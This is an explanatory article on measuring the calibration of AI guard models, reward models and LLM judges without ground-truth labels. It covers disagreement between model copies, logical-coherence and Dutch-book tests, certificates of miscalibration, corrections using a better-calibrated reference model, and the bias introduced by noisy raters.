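In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and found that the rate at which the two disagreed on unlabelled test images was close to their error rate. This is surprising because two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of images could disagree on anywhere from none to two thirds of them. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, copies that differed in both training data and initial weights had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. For copies that differed only in initial weights, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%.

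Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement between two copies of a model equals the expected error of one copy if the ensemble of all copies is calibrated. They call this equality between disagreement and error the generalization disagreement equality. The ensemble's probability for a label is the share of copies that choose it.

Take the prompts that a share $q$ of copies call unsafe. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such a prompt with probability $2q(1-q)$, since either one can be the copy that says "unsafe". If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these prompts really are unsafe. A random copy gets each of those wrong with probability $1-q$, and each safe prompt wrong with probability $q$. Its expected error is

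$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

the same as the disagreement.

The proof assumes calibration when it sets the fraction of unsafe prompts to $q$, so using the method to measure calibration is circular. Suppose 90% of copies call each of the 1,000 prompts unsafe. Two copies then disagree 18% of the time, whether 900 or 600 of the prompts are harmful. The expected error is also 18% in the first case, but it is 42% in the second. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unless we already know calibration holds, checking it would take labelled test data, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

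*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the disagreement rate is the error that the ensemble predicts for itself. Calibration guarantees that predicted and actual error match, but they can also match without calibration. The difference between the two errors follows the same formula as the difference between actual and self-expected Brier scores, so overconfidence on some cases can again cancel underconfidence on others.

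Kirsch and Gal also tested an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using both CIFAR-10 and a shifted dataset with the same classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose and was worse overall on the shifted data. Yet the actual error rose almost in line with the disagreement rate, which the calibration measures don't explain. Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held under many changes of image style but failed under some, such as when pretrained models were trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning sign even without a guarantee.

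Shared training labels can make the equality fail for safety classifiers. If the people who labelled the training data overlooked a policy clause about fiction, every copy may learn to pass stories that break the policy, and the copies would then agree completely on those stories even though they were all wrong.

### What can break the tie

To tell the two worlds apart, the auditor needs information from outside the model's scores, and each source of information depends on an assumption:

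| What the auditor adds | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Logical relations between events | The events really are related as stated, such as two prompts that make the same request. |
| A trusted second model | Its probabilities are better calibrated than those of the audited model. |
| Several unreliable raters | Once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes do not depend on another's. |
| A few trusted labels | The labels are correct, and the labelled prompts are a random sample of the traffic. |
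| A known relation to labelled data | The auditor knows what stayed the same between the old data and the new. |

Checking the logical relations between a model's outputs can prove that the model is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a guard that gives 0.9 to every version of a prompt is consistent whatever the true labels are. A second model can also be used for the audit, and it does not have to be stronger than the audited one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one.

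One unreliable rater is generally not enough to measure calibration. Suppose a rater calls 660 of the 1,000 prompts harmful and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. Then 900 prompts are harmful if the rater catches 70% of harmful prompts, but only 600 are if it catches 90%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves the point with an example in which the same data from one rater are compatible with calibration errors of 1/8 and 5/32.

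Trusted labels are the most direct way to tell the two worlds apart. On average, 18 of 20 randomly drawn prompts would be harmful in the first world and 12 in the second. Adding unlabelled data can make estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) combines a model's confidence on unlabelled data with some labelled examples to estimate accuracy, and the estimate is unbiased even if the confidences are wrong.

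Labels from older data help only if the auditor knows how the new data differ. Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only when the auditor's assumptions allow only one relation between the new inputs and their labels. Suppose half of the old prompts were harmful, and a guard gave a score of 0.8 to 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, and 0.2 to the rest. The guard was perfectly calibrated on that data. In the new traffic, 26% of prompts score 0.8.

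If each kind of prompt is as likely to be harmful as before, and only the mix of prompts has changed (covariate shift), the guard is still calibrated. But the same 26% would appear if harmful and harmless prompts each looked as they did before and the share of harmful prompts had fallen to 10% (label shift). Then only 31% of the prompts scored 0.8 and 3% of those scored 0.2 would be harmful, and the guard's ECE would be about 26%.

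## What do contradictions among a model's own probabilities show?

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose a guard model gives a prompt a 0.7 probability of breaking a policy and, when asked separately, a 0.6 probability of complying with it. These add up to more than 1, so an auditor knows without a label that at least one differs from the true probability. Such contradictions can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated, but their absence proves very little, partly because many reward models and classifiers are designed in a way that guarantees they pass the usual coherence tests.

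### Tests based on logical relations

| Relation | What the laws of probability require | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation sum to 1. | "Breaks the policy" 0.7, "complies" 0.6 |
| Swapped order | Showing B before A doesn't change the probability that A is better. | A gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second |
| Implication | A narrow harm is no more probable than the broad category that contains it. | "Bomb-making" 0.5, "weapons" 0.3 |
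| Partition | Labels of which exactly one applies sum to 1. | Mild 0.5, moderate 0.4, severe 0.3 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability. | 0.2 for one wording, 0.6 for the other |

Every test depends on the auditor correctly stating how the probabilities should be related. This assumption is riskiest for paraphrases, since a reworded prompt may differ slightly in meaning and so warrant a different probability.

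Transitivity means that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, but the majority preferences of a group need not be transitive. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that gives each of these preferences a probability of two thirds is correct about these raters. The laws of probability do limit how strong such a cycle can be. Any single ranking makes at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true, so their probabilities must sum to between 1 and 2. An LLM judge that gives 0.8 to all three has a sum of 2.4, which no population of raters with consistent rankings could produce.

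### Dutch books and a guaranteed improvement

The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities are coherent exactly when they don't allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets against them that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A bettor can sell one ticket on each at those prices, for a total of 1.20, where a ticket pays 1 if its outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.20.

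Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measure of incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the probability given to event $i$, $b_i$ the amount staked on it (negative for a bet against it), and $z_i$ 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\text{possible outcomes}} \; \sum_i b_i (z_i - p_i).$$

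A linear program solves this for all the events at once, so it catches contradictions that checking two events at a time would miss, such as the cycle of three 0.8s. For the pair (0.6, 0.6), the bettor stakes half a unit against each event and earns 0.10. That profit equals the smallest change that would make the pair coherent, where a change is measured by its largest adjustment to any one probability.

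Incoherent probabilities can also be improved without knowing the outcome. The auditor replaces them with the nearest coherent set, which for (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). If the event occurs, the summed Brier score falls from

$$(0.6-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2 = 0.52 \quad\text{to}\quad (0.5-1)^2 + (0.5-0)^2 = 0.50,$$

and by symmetry it falls by the same amount if the event doesn't occur. The reason is geometric. The coherent sets of probabilities form a convex shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point on it brings you closer to every point of the shape, including whichever corner turns out to be true. The squared distance to that corner falls by at least the squared length of the move, here $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

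The guarantee covers only the total Brier score. If the event occurs, its score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the negation's falls from 0.36 to 0.25. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) proves that any label-free change to the answers to a single question could worsen that question's expected Brier score, unless the event is certain or impossible. Repair can also increase calibration error as measured by ECE. In Kato's example, a model always gives three mutually exclusive labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The nearest coherent set is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Switching to it lowers the summed squared error from 0.17 to 0.14 but raises the summed absolute error from 0.5 to 0.6.

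### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but incoherent

A safety classifier that gives every harmless prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful and a 0.1 probability of being harmless is coherent, because the two probabilities sum to 1, and it would pass every negation test.

The opposite case is less obvious. Suppose that prompts fall into two equally large groups, and that the auditor asks a guard about an event and its negation in separate calls:

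| | Probability of the event | Probability of its negation | Sum | True frequency of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The guard's answers about the event and its negation contradict each other on every prompt, but both sets of answers are calibrated. The event occurs in 60% of all the prompts to which the guard gives 0.6. The negation is true 60% of the time in group 1 and 20% of the time in group 2, which matches the guard's answers. The contradictions here show that the answers about the event lack discrimination, because they don't separate the two groups as the answers about the negation do.

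The contradictions cancel in the averages, which are 0.6 and 0.4. They must cancel when both sets of answers are calibrated, because each average then equals the event's true frequency, and true frequencies can't contradict each other. Contradictory averages therefore do show that at least one set of answers is miscalibrated. If a guard's average answers to a question and its negation sum to 1.2, the ECEs of the two questions must add up to at least 0.2. The auditor can't tell how that error is divided between them, since either question could account for all of it.

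### Why a scalar reward model passes automatically

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the odds that A beats B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, so

$$e^{r_A - r_C} = e^{r_A - r_B} \times e^{r_B - r_C},$$

which means that the odds multiply. A probability of 0.8 for A over B is odds of 4, and 0.6 for B over C is odds of 1.5. The odds of A over C must then be 6, which is a probability of $6/7 = 0.857$.

Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score difference, and $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, so the order test can't fail either. No coherence test on comparisons between fixed scores can fail. The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to every ranking of the responses, and its pair probabilities are the same as Bradley-Terry's, so any set of scores, even random ones, corresponds to a coherent distribution over rankings. Doubling the scores in the example gives 0.94, 0.69 and 0.97, which are just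 as coherent. These tests can't detect a wrong scale, which is the most obvious way for a reward model to be miscalibrated.

The formula is stricter than coherence, which allows any probability from 0.4 to 1 for A over C in the first example. A reward model can therefore be coherent and still unable to match the raters' real shares.

Some consistency tests still apply to reward models. An auditor can reword the prompt without changing its meaning and check whether the probability that A beats B stays the same. The auditor should compare score differences rather than raw scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. An outcome reward model gives the probability that a solution is correct. If a problem has only one correct answer, the probabilities for two solutions with different answers shouldn't sum to more than 1, so 0.9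 and 0.7 contradict each other.

Generative judges, which read both responses in one prompt and write a verdict, have no such built-in structure, so the swapped-order and three-way-cycle tests apply in full. Developers often average a judge's probabilities over both orders. If A gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, the average of 0.65 is also the nearest coherent answer by squared distance, the measure used in the Brier score. Averaging removes the contradiction, so the order test can't detect it afterwards.

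A guard model that normalises over "safe" and "unsafe" likewise passes the negation test automatically within a single call, so the auditor has to ask the opposite question in a separate prompt. Classifiers with several harm categories offer better tests. The overall probability of a violation must be at least as high as the probability of the most likely category. If the categories cover the whole policy, it must also be no higher than the sum of their probabilities. For example, if two categories cover the whole policy and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, an overall probability below 0.4 or above 0.6 is incoherent. An auditor can also test guards that take the policy as part of their input, such as Llama Guard, by deleting a prohibition from the policy, which should never raise the probability of a violation.

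### Contradictions in practice

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models often broke the laws of probability in ways that resemble systematic human errors. More recent models still do, though by very different amounts. In a September 2026 paper that shares the title *Beyond calibration* with the 2022 work on grouping loss, Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether it applied and whether it did not.

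Jev's probabilities for a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would explain a gap of only 0.013. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the average error was 0.293 when its probabilities were read from the next-token scores of "yes" and "no", which is how many guard models produce theirs. For one label, it gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", a sum of only 0.53. When the same model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122, and the sums were usually too high instead of too low. The contradictions thus depend on how the auditor extracts the probabilities, so a coherence test should use the same method as the deployed system.

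The averages also revealed a calibration error. Since exactly one of three labels applies to each item, a third of the single-label statements are true, whichever labels are correct. Jev gave the statements an average probability of 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. An auditor who asked Jev to choose among the three labels in one question would have missed this error, because Jev normalises the probabilities for that kind of question to sum to 1.

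### Certificates of miscalibration

Kato develops this reasoning into a general method. For each input, the auditor asks the model a fixed bundle of logically related questions. The method then returns a certificate, which is a lower bound, at a stated level of confidence, on the weighted average of the questions' ECEs. If the bound holds, at least one question has an ECE as large as the certificate. A certificate of zero means only that the test found no proof of miscalibration.

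The method imagines a bettor. For each question $i$, the bettor chooses a stake $u_i$ between −1 and 1 that depends only on the model's answer $q_i$ to that question. A positive stake is a bet that the answer is too high. With question weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the profit on one input is

$$\sum_i w_i\, u_i(q_i)\,(q_i - z_i).$$

The auditor doesn't know the true outcomes $z_i$, so the method uses the smallest profit over all outcomes that the logical relations allow. On average, this worst-case profit can't exceed the real profit, and the real profit can't exceed the weighted average ECE. The second bound holds because, among inputs with the same answer, the average of $q_i - z_i$ is the calibration gap at that answer, and no stake is larger than 1. So any positive expected worst-case profit proves miscalibration. For example, if a model always answers 0.6 to both a question and its negation,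 constant stakes of 1 give a profit of $0.5(0.6 - 1) + 0.5(0.6 - 0) = 0.10$ on every input.

Stakes that vary with the answer can prove miscalibration even when the average answers are coherent. In one of Kato's examples, the answers to a question and its negation are (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), each a quarter of the time. The average answer to each question is 0.5. If the answers of 0 and 1 are right, the negation is always true when its answer is 0.75 and never true when its answer is 0.25, so those answers are off by 0.25. The average ECE of the two questions is then 1/16, and Kato shows that no assignment of labels makes it smaller. The average weighted distance from each pair of answers to the nearest coherent pair is 3/16, so an auditor who reported that distance as calibration error would claim three times as much as the answers can prove.

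The algorithm learns the stakes as it goes:

1. The auditor fixes the questions, their weights and the logical relations, and sets all stakes to zero.
2. For each new input, the auditor collects the model's answers, computes the profit from the current stakes under every possible label, and records the smallest.
3. The auditor then adjusts the stakes slightly in the direction that would have raised this smallest profit, and uses them for the next input.
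4. For each candidate value $\tau$ of the certificate, an imaginary capital starts at 1. After each input, the auditor multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(d - \tau)$, where $d$ is the recorded profit and $\lambda$ is a fraction of at most one half, chosen before seeing the input.

If the expected worst-case profit is at most $\tau$, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The certificate is the largest $\tau$ for which the capital has reached $1/\alpha$. The auditor can check the certificate after every input and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

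The stakes must change gradually with the answer, because unrestricted stakes make the bound unstable. Suppose a model answers the question with 0 half the time and 1 the other half. It answers the negation with 0.499 when its first answer is 0, and with 0.501 when its first answer is 1. If the stakes can differ freely between 0.499 and 0.501, the bound is just over 0.25, but rounding both values to 0.50 reduces it to zero. Gradual stakes avoid such jumps and give a smaller bound, which in an unlimited sample is still positive whenever the exact bound is.

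The guarantee holds only if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the logical relations are correct. Kato shows that leaving out one possible label can produce a positive certificate for a calibrated, coherent model. An auditor who treated overlapping harm categories as mutually exclusive could make a similar mistake.

Kato tested four models on two topic-classification datasets, with 12 questions per input on AG News and 47 on DBpedia-14. He preregistered the main analysis and used a joint confidence level of 95% for all the certificates.

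| Model | AG News, varying stakes | AG News, constant stakes | DBpedia-14, varying stakes | DBpedia-14, constant stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.031 | not run | not run |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.186 | 0.194 | 0.197 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

All seven registered certificates, which used varying stakes, were positive, and they first became positive after 170 to 1,580 inputs. They were about 50% to 90% as large as ECE estimates made with labels, so a substantial part of these models' calibration error was detectable from contradictions. Jev on DBpedia-14 did not pass the pilot that decided which pairs to test.

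Constant stakes, which test only the average answers, did about as well as varying ones. This helps auditors, because comparing averages is much simpler than learning stakes. The evidence does not yet extend to safety, because none of the four models is a guard or a reward model and the labels are topics rather than harms. A model asked only one question can receive a positive certificate only if the event is certain or impossible, which agrees with Wang's impossibility theorem.

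### Do contradictory models make worse predictions?

Contradictions might predict errors even where they prove nothing about calibration. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions about future events. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the size of the violations with Brier scores once the events resolved. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the dataset and the measure of violation. The forecasters' error rates on the MMLU exam questions had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.55 with the same Brier scores.

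The best predictor of Brier scores was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Its correlations were between 0.69 and 0.92. The negation check correlated positively with Brier scores on prediction-market questions (0.60 and 0.67) but negatively on questions generated from news articles (−0.36 and −0.13). A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything, so this check alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

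Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. This is compatible with the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, because the guarantee covers the total over a group of related questions and this forecaster kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. The guaranteed gain is also small. For example, changing (0.5, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.55) lowers the summed Brier score by 0.005.

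Andrews and Sarkar later found a stronger relation across 15 models that forecast stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score. But the most incoherent model's guaranteed betting loss was about 100 times that of the least incoherent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Incoherence therefore ranked these models well, but its size was a poor guide to how much worse one model's predictions were than another's. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also increase incoherence tenfold.

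Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compares answers from the same model, because comparisons between models may only reflect that better models do better on everything. Seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave the probability of a claim directly and also in parts, such as the probability that a source is careful and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it isn't. The law of total probability combines the parts into a second estimate. In every model, direct answers that were further from this second estimate tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

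Some of the disagreement between direct and combined answers was noise that averaging could remove. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the two, 0.26 in log-odds. When Potash reworded the questions and removed the variation between wordings, a gap of 0.11 remained for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. In cases of strong contradiction, the direct answer was usually worse than the combined one for Gemini but usually better for Claude Haiku 5.5. An auditor can therefore use large contradictions to choose which cases to send to human reviewers, but needs labels to learn which answer to trust.

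## What can a second, better-calibrated model show?

A scalar reward model passes most coherence tests by design, but its probabilities can still contradict those of another model. If no possible set of outcomes would make both models calibrated, at least one of them is miscalibrated, and an auditor can detect this from unlabelled data. To work out which, the auditor has to trust one of them. Kong and colleagues assume that a weaker reference model is better calibrated than the audited model, and use it to correct the audited model's probabilities.

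### Mutual calibration

Two models are mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of outputs and outcomes matches the outputs both models gave and makes both models calibrated. Such models can still both be badly miscalibrated, because the definition doesn't require the actual outcomes to follow that distribution.

In Kong and colleagues' example, two models predict whether an investment will double in value. The audited model gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, while the reference gives 50% for all of them. If the audited model is calibrated, 40% of the investments double, but if the reference is calibrated, 50% do. The models are therefore not mutually calibrated, and their ECEs must add up to at least 0.10 whatever the true frequency is. An auditor can report this lower bound without trusting either model. If the auditor also knows that the reference's ECE is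 at most 0.03, the audited model's must be at least 0.07.

Kong and colleagues define this smallest possible combined error for any pair of models. They also relate it to the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading with both, much as a Dutch book guarantees a profit from a single model's contradictions.

Two models can also contradict each other when their averages agree. Suppose a guard model gives 500 prompts a 0.9 probability of harm and another 500 a 0.1 probability, while a reference model gives the same two groups 0.6 and 0.4. Both averages are 0.5, but the share of harmful prompts in the first group can't be both 0.9 and 0.6.

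The contradiction can disappear if the reference divides the prompts differently. Suppose it gives 0.6 to half of each of the guard's groups and 0.4 to the other half. The following counts of harmful prompts would make both models calibrated:

| | Guard gives 0.9 | Guard gives 0.1 | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gives 0.6 | 250 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 300 of 500 |
| Reference gives 0.4 | 200 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 200 of 500 |
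| Total harmful | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

The models therefore pass the test, but the real counts could be quite different. If 180 and 120 prompts in the top row are harmful, and 120 and 80 in the second row, the reference is still calibrated, but only 60% of the guard's 0.9s and 40% of its 0.1s are harmful, which gives the guard an ECE of 0.30. So a model can pass this test against a perfectly calibrated reference and still be very overconfident.

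A linear program can find suitable counts or prove that none exist. It needs both models' outputs on the same prompts, because each model's list of probabilities, taken separately, is the same in the contradictory case as in the compatible one.

### Correcting the audited model

If the auditor trusts the reference, the contradiction also indicates how to improve the audited model. The method has four steps:

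1. Run both models on unlabelled inputs and count how often each pair of outputs occurs.
2. Find all the outcome frequencies that would make the reference calibrated.
3. Among these, choose the frequencies closest to the audited model's own probabilities, with distance measured by the chosen proper scoring rule.
4. Replace each of the audited model's outputs with the corresponding frequency. The reference is no longer needed after this step.

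In the investment example, the new probabilities $a$ and $b$ must average 50%. Under the Brier score, the method minimises

$$\tfrac12(a-0.1)^2 + \tfrac12(b-0.7)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b = 0.5,$$

which gives 20% and 80%. Under log loss the answer is slightly different, about 18% and 82%.

Kong and colleagues prove that, whenever the reference model is calibrated, the adjustment lowers expected loss by at least the distance moved, which here is 0.01 on the Brier score. The geometry is the same as for moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. If the two models are mutually calibrated, the distance is zero, and no other adjustment can guarantee an improvement, because the audited model might already be calibrated.

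As with those repairs, the guarantee covers only the average score. If 30% of the investments in the first group double and 70% of those in the second do, the correction changes the second group's accurate prediction of 70% to 80%, but the average Brier score improves by 0.01.

A miscalibrated reference weakens the guarantee. The improvement is then at least

$$A - B\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $A$ is the improvement guaranteed with a perfect reference, $\varepsilon$ is the reference's calibration error summed over the possible outcomes, and $B$ grows with the size of the correction. This bound is very cautious. In the investment example, it guarantees an improvement only if the reference's 50% is within a quarter of a percentage point of the true frequency. A direct calculation shows that the correction actually helps whenever the true frequency is above 45%, the midpoint between the two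 models' averages. If the true frequency is 40%, as the audited model's average implies, the correction makes the Brier score worse by 0.01.

### Pre-trained models as references

The usual candidate for a reference model is a pre-trained language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy on an enormous amount of text, and the resulting models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training tends to make them more accurate but overconfident.

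*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to fit a temperature without labels. Its method, DACA, chooses the temperature that brings the later model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's, using only questions on which both choose the same answer. When they disagree, the pre-trained model gives the later model's answer a low probability, although the later model is more often right. Including those questions would push the temperature too high and make the later model underconfident. The two models don't need to be related. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

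Kong and colleagues compared their correction with DACA on three models, using the pre-trained version of each as its reference. They fitted both methods on 1,531 unlabelled exam questions and tested them on the 14,042 questions of MMLU:

| ECE on MMLU | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reference | 2.66% | 0.90% | 5.58% |
| Instruction-tuned model, uncorrected | 14.90% | 26.13% | 20.79% |
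| Corrected with the projection | 4.99% | 14.26% | 6.34% |
| Corrected with DACA | 9.02% | 3.56% | 5.35% |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 4.83% | 3.88% | 3.29% |

A version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins gives similar results. The projection reduces it from 17.5% to 4.8% for Qwen and from 28.6% to 14.2% for Llama, while DACA reduces Llama's to 3.4%. The projection thus worked about as well as labelled temperature scaling for Qwen but left about half of Llama's error. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker Llama result to the Llama reference, which gave low confidence to unusually many answers and so provided less information for correcting the other model.

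A reference needs to be informative as well as calibrated. As a check, Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave every option the same probability. This reference is calibrated by construction, but it reduced Qwen's ECE only from 14.9% to 13.7%.

The results also depend on how finely the method groups the outputs. The table's figures come from rounding confidences to the nearest 0.01. Rounding to the nearest 0.002 lowered Llama's ECE to 5.7% but raised Qwen's to 9.9%, and an auditor would need labels to know which setting was better.

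Groups that are too small create a more serious problem for an audit. If no two prompts receive the same output, each prompt forms its own group. A 0.6 from one calibrated model and a 0.9 from another then look like a contradiction, although both models can be correct on average over many prompts. The auditor should use groups large enough to estimate frequencies, represent each group by its average output, and confirm any contradiction on fresh data.

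Choosing the reference model may itself require labels. Kong and colleagues estimate that showing the pre-trained model was better calibrated took about 50 to 110 labelled MMLU questions, depending on the model, and 750 labelled questions for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. A better-calibrated reference can also still be poorly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, the Ministral reference had an ECE of 13.5%, compared with 16.9% for the instruction-tuned model. The projection still reduced the instruction-tuned model's ECE to 5.7%, while DACA left it almost unchanged at 16.7%.

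### Borrowing the reference's confidence directly

A reference model can be well calibrated on its own answers but poorly calibrated on the audited model's, so keeping the audited model's answer and using the reference's probability for it may not improve calibration much. Kong and colleagues tried this on a cleaned-up subset of MMLU. The Qwen reference had an ECE of only about 3% on its own answers, but the probabilities it gave to the instruction-tuned model's answers had an ECE of 12.3%, hardly better than the instruction-tuned model's own 12.7%.

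*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) applies the shortcut to written answers. It feeds each answer into the pre-trained model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. A variant saves computation by learning to predict the pre-trained model's internal state from the later model's, so the pre-trained model does not have to process every answer. On TriviaQA, the direct version reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 17.3% to 3.1%. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the three tested models started with ECEs of 44% to 60% and still had 21% to 32% after correction. Temperature scaling with labels reduced the ECEs to between 5% and 13%.

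One weakness of BaseCal is that its average token probability measures how predictable the wording is. A correct answer phrased unusually can get a low value, and a common misconception can get a high one, so there is no general reason to expect the average to equal the probability that the answer is correct.

An auditor can't assume that a pre-trained model will be a good reference for a new kind of model just because this worked for an earlier kind. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On every model and dataset, confidence from the paired pre-trained model performed worse than self-consistency, which is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer.

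### References for guard models and reward models

These experiments all use questions with known answers, and none includes a safety classifier or a reward model. Kong and colleagues list subjective annotation as a possible future use of their method. Guard models are easier to audit this way in one respect, because the guard model and the second model can both give a probability for the same event, "this prompt is unsafe". The auditor therefore avoids the problem of asking one model about another's answer.

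Finding a trustworthy reference is harder. The pre-trained model behind a guard was trained on many exam questions and answers, but perhaps never on the policy that the guard enforces, so good calibration on MMLU is little evidence that it can estimate how often prompts break that policy. The pre-trained version of a reward model also lacks the layer that produces the score. The auditor would have to prompt it to say which response is better, and its answer might depend on the order of the responses.

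DACA also has a weakness when there are only two verdicts. If a guard and its reference disagree, the reference must give the guard's verdict a probability below 0.5. The temperature that best fits that prompt alone is infinite, which makes the guard's probability 0.5. DACA avoids this by dropping the prompt. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) criticises the method for discarding all data on which the two models disagree. For a guard, those data could include the unfamiliar jailbreaks on which its probabilities are least reliable.

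A base rate can be a better reference than a language model. Suppose trusted labels on a random sample show that 5% of prompts are harmful, and a guard's average output on the same traffic is 12%. Apart from sampling error, its ECE must be at least seven percentage points. The same check cannot detect miscalibration in a reward model, because every reward model's probabilities average about 0.5 when the auditor randomizes the order of the responses.

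The reference has to separate the pairs in much the same way as the audited model to detect a wrong scale in reward scores. If the reference's score differences were exactly half as large as the audited model's, every pair with a probability of 0.88 under the audited model would have 0.73 under the reference, and the two could not both be calibrated. A reference that ranked the pairs very differently could miss the same overconfidence, as in the table of 1,000 prompts.

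The test cannot detect errors that both models share, because two models that agree completely always pass. Such errors are especially likely when developers built the guard from the reference model, since the two share weights and training text. An unrelated reference reduces the risk, but its labellers may have made the same mistakes as the guard's.

The reference can also be calibrated to the wrong target. If the audited reward model matches the rater distribution but the reference is calibrated to majority labels, their probabilities can differ. An auditor who trusted the reference and adjusted the reward model to match it would make correct probabilities overconfident.

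## Can several unreliable raters replace the true label?

If every prompt has one correct label, such as whether it breaks a written policy, an auditor can treat raters' votes as noisy measurements of that label. If the auditor knows how often a rater errs, they can remove the effect of those errors from a calibration estimate. With enough raters, the auditor can estimate the error rates from the votes alone, but only if the raters don't tend to make the same mistakes, and LLM judges often do.

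### How rater errors distort a calibration estimate

Suppose a rater flags 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a bin where 60% of the prompts are harmful, the rater says yes to

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 52\%$$

of them. A guard model that gives these prompts a 0.6 probability of harm is calibrated, but it looks wrong by 8 points.

In general, let $a$ be the rater's false-positive rate, $b$ the true-positive rate and $m$ the true frequency of harm in a bin. The rater says yes with frequency

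$$y = a + (b-a)\,m.$$

For this rater, a bin with 5% harmful prompts appears to have 13.5%, and a bin with 95% appears to have 76.5%. The rater's errors pull every frequency towards one third, so a calibrated guard looks overconfident at both ends of the scale.

Neither adding prompts nor averaging the votes of several raters with the same error rates reduces this bias. Majority voting helps if the raters err independently, but three such raters would still produce a yes majority on only 55% of the prompts in the 60% bin.

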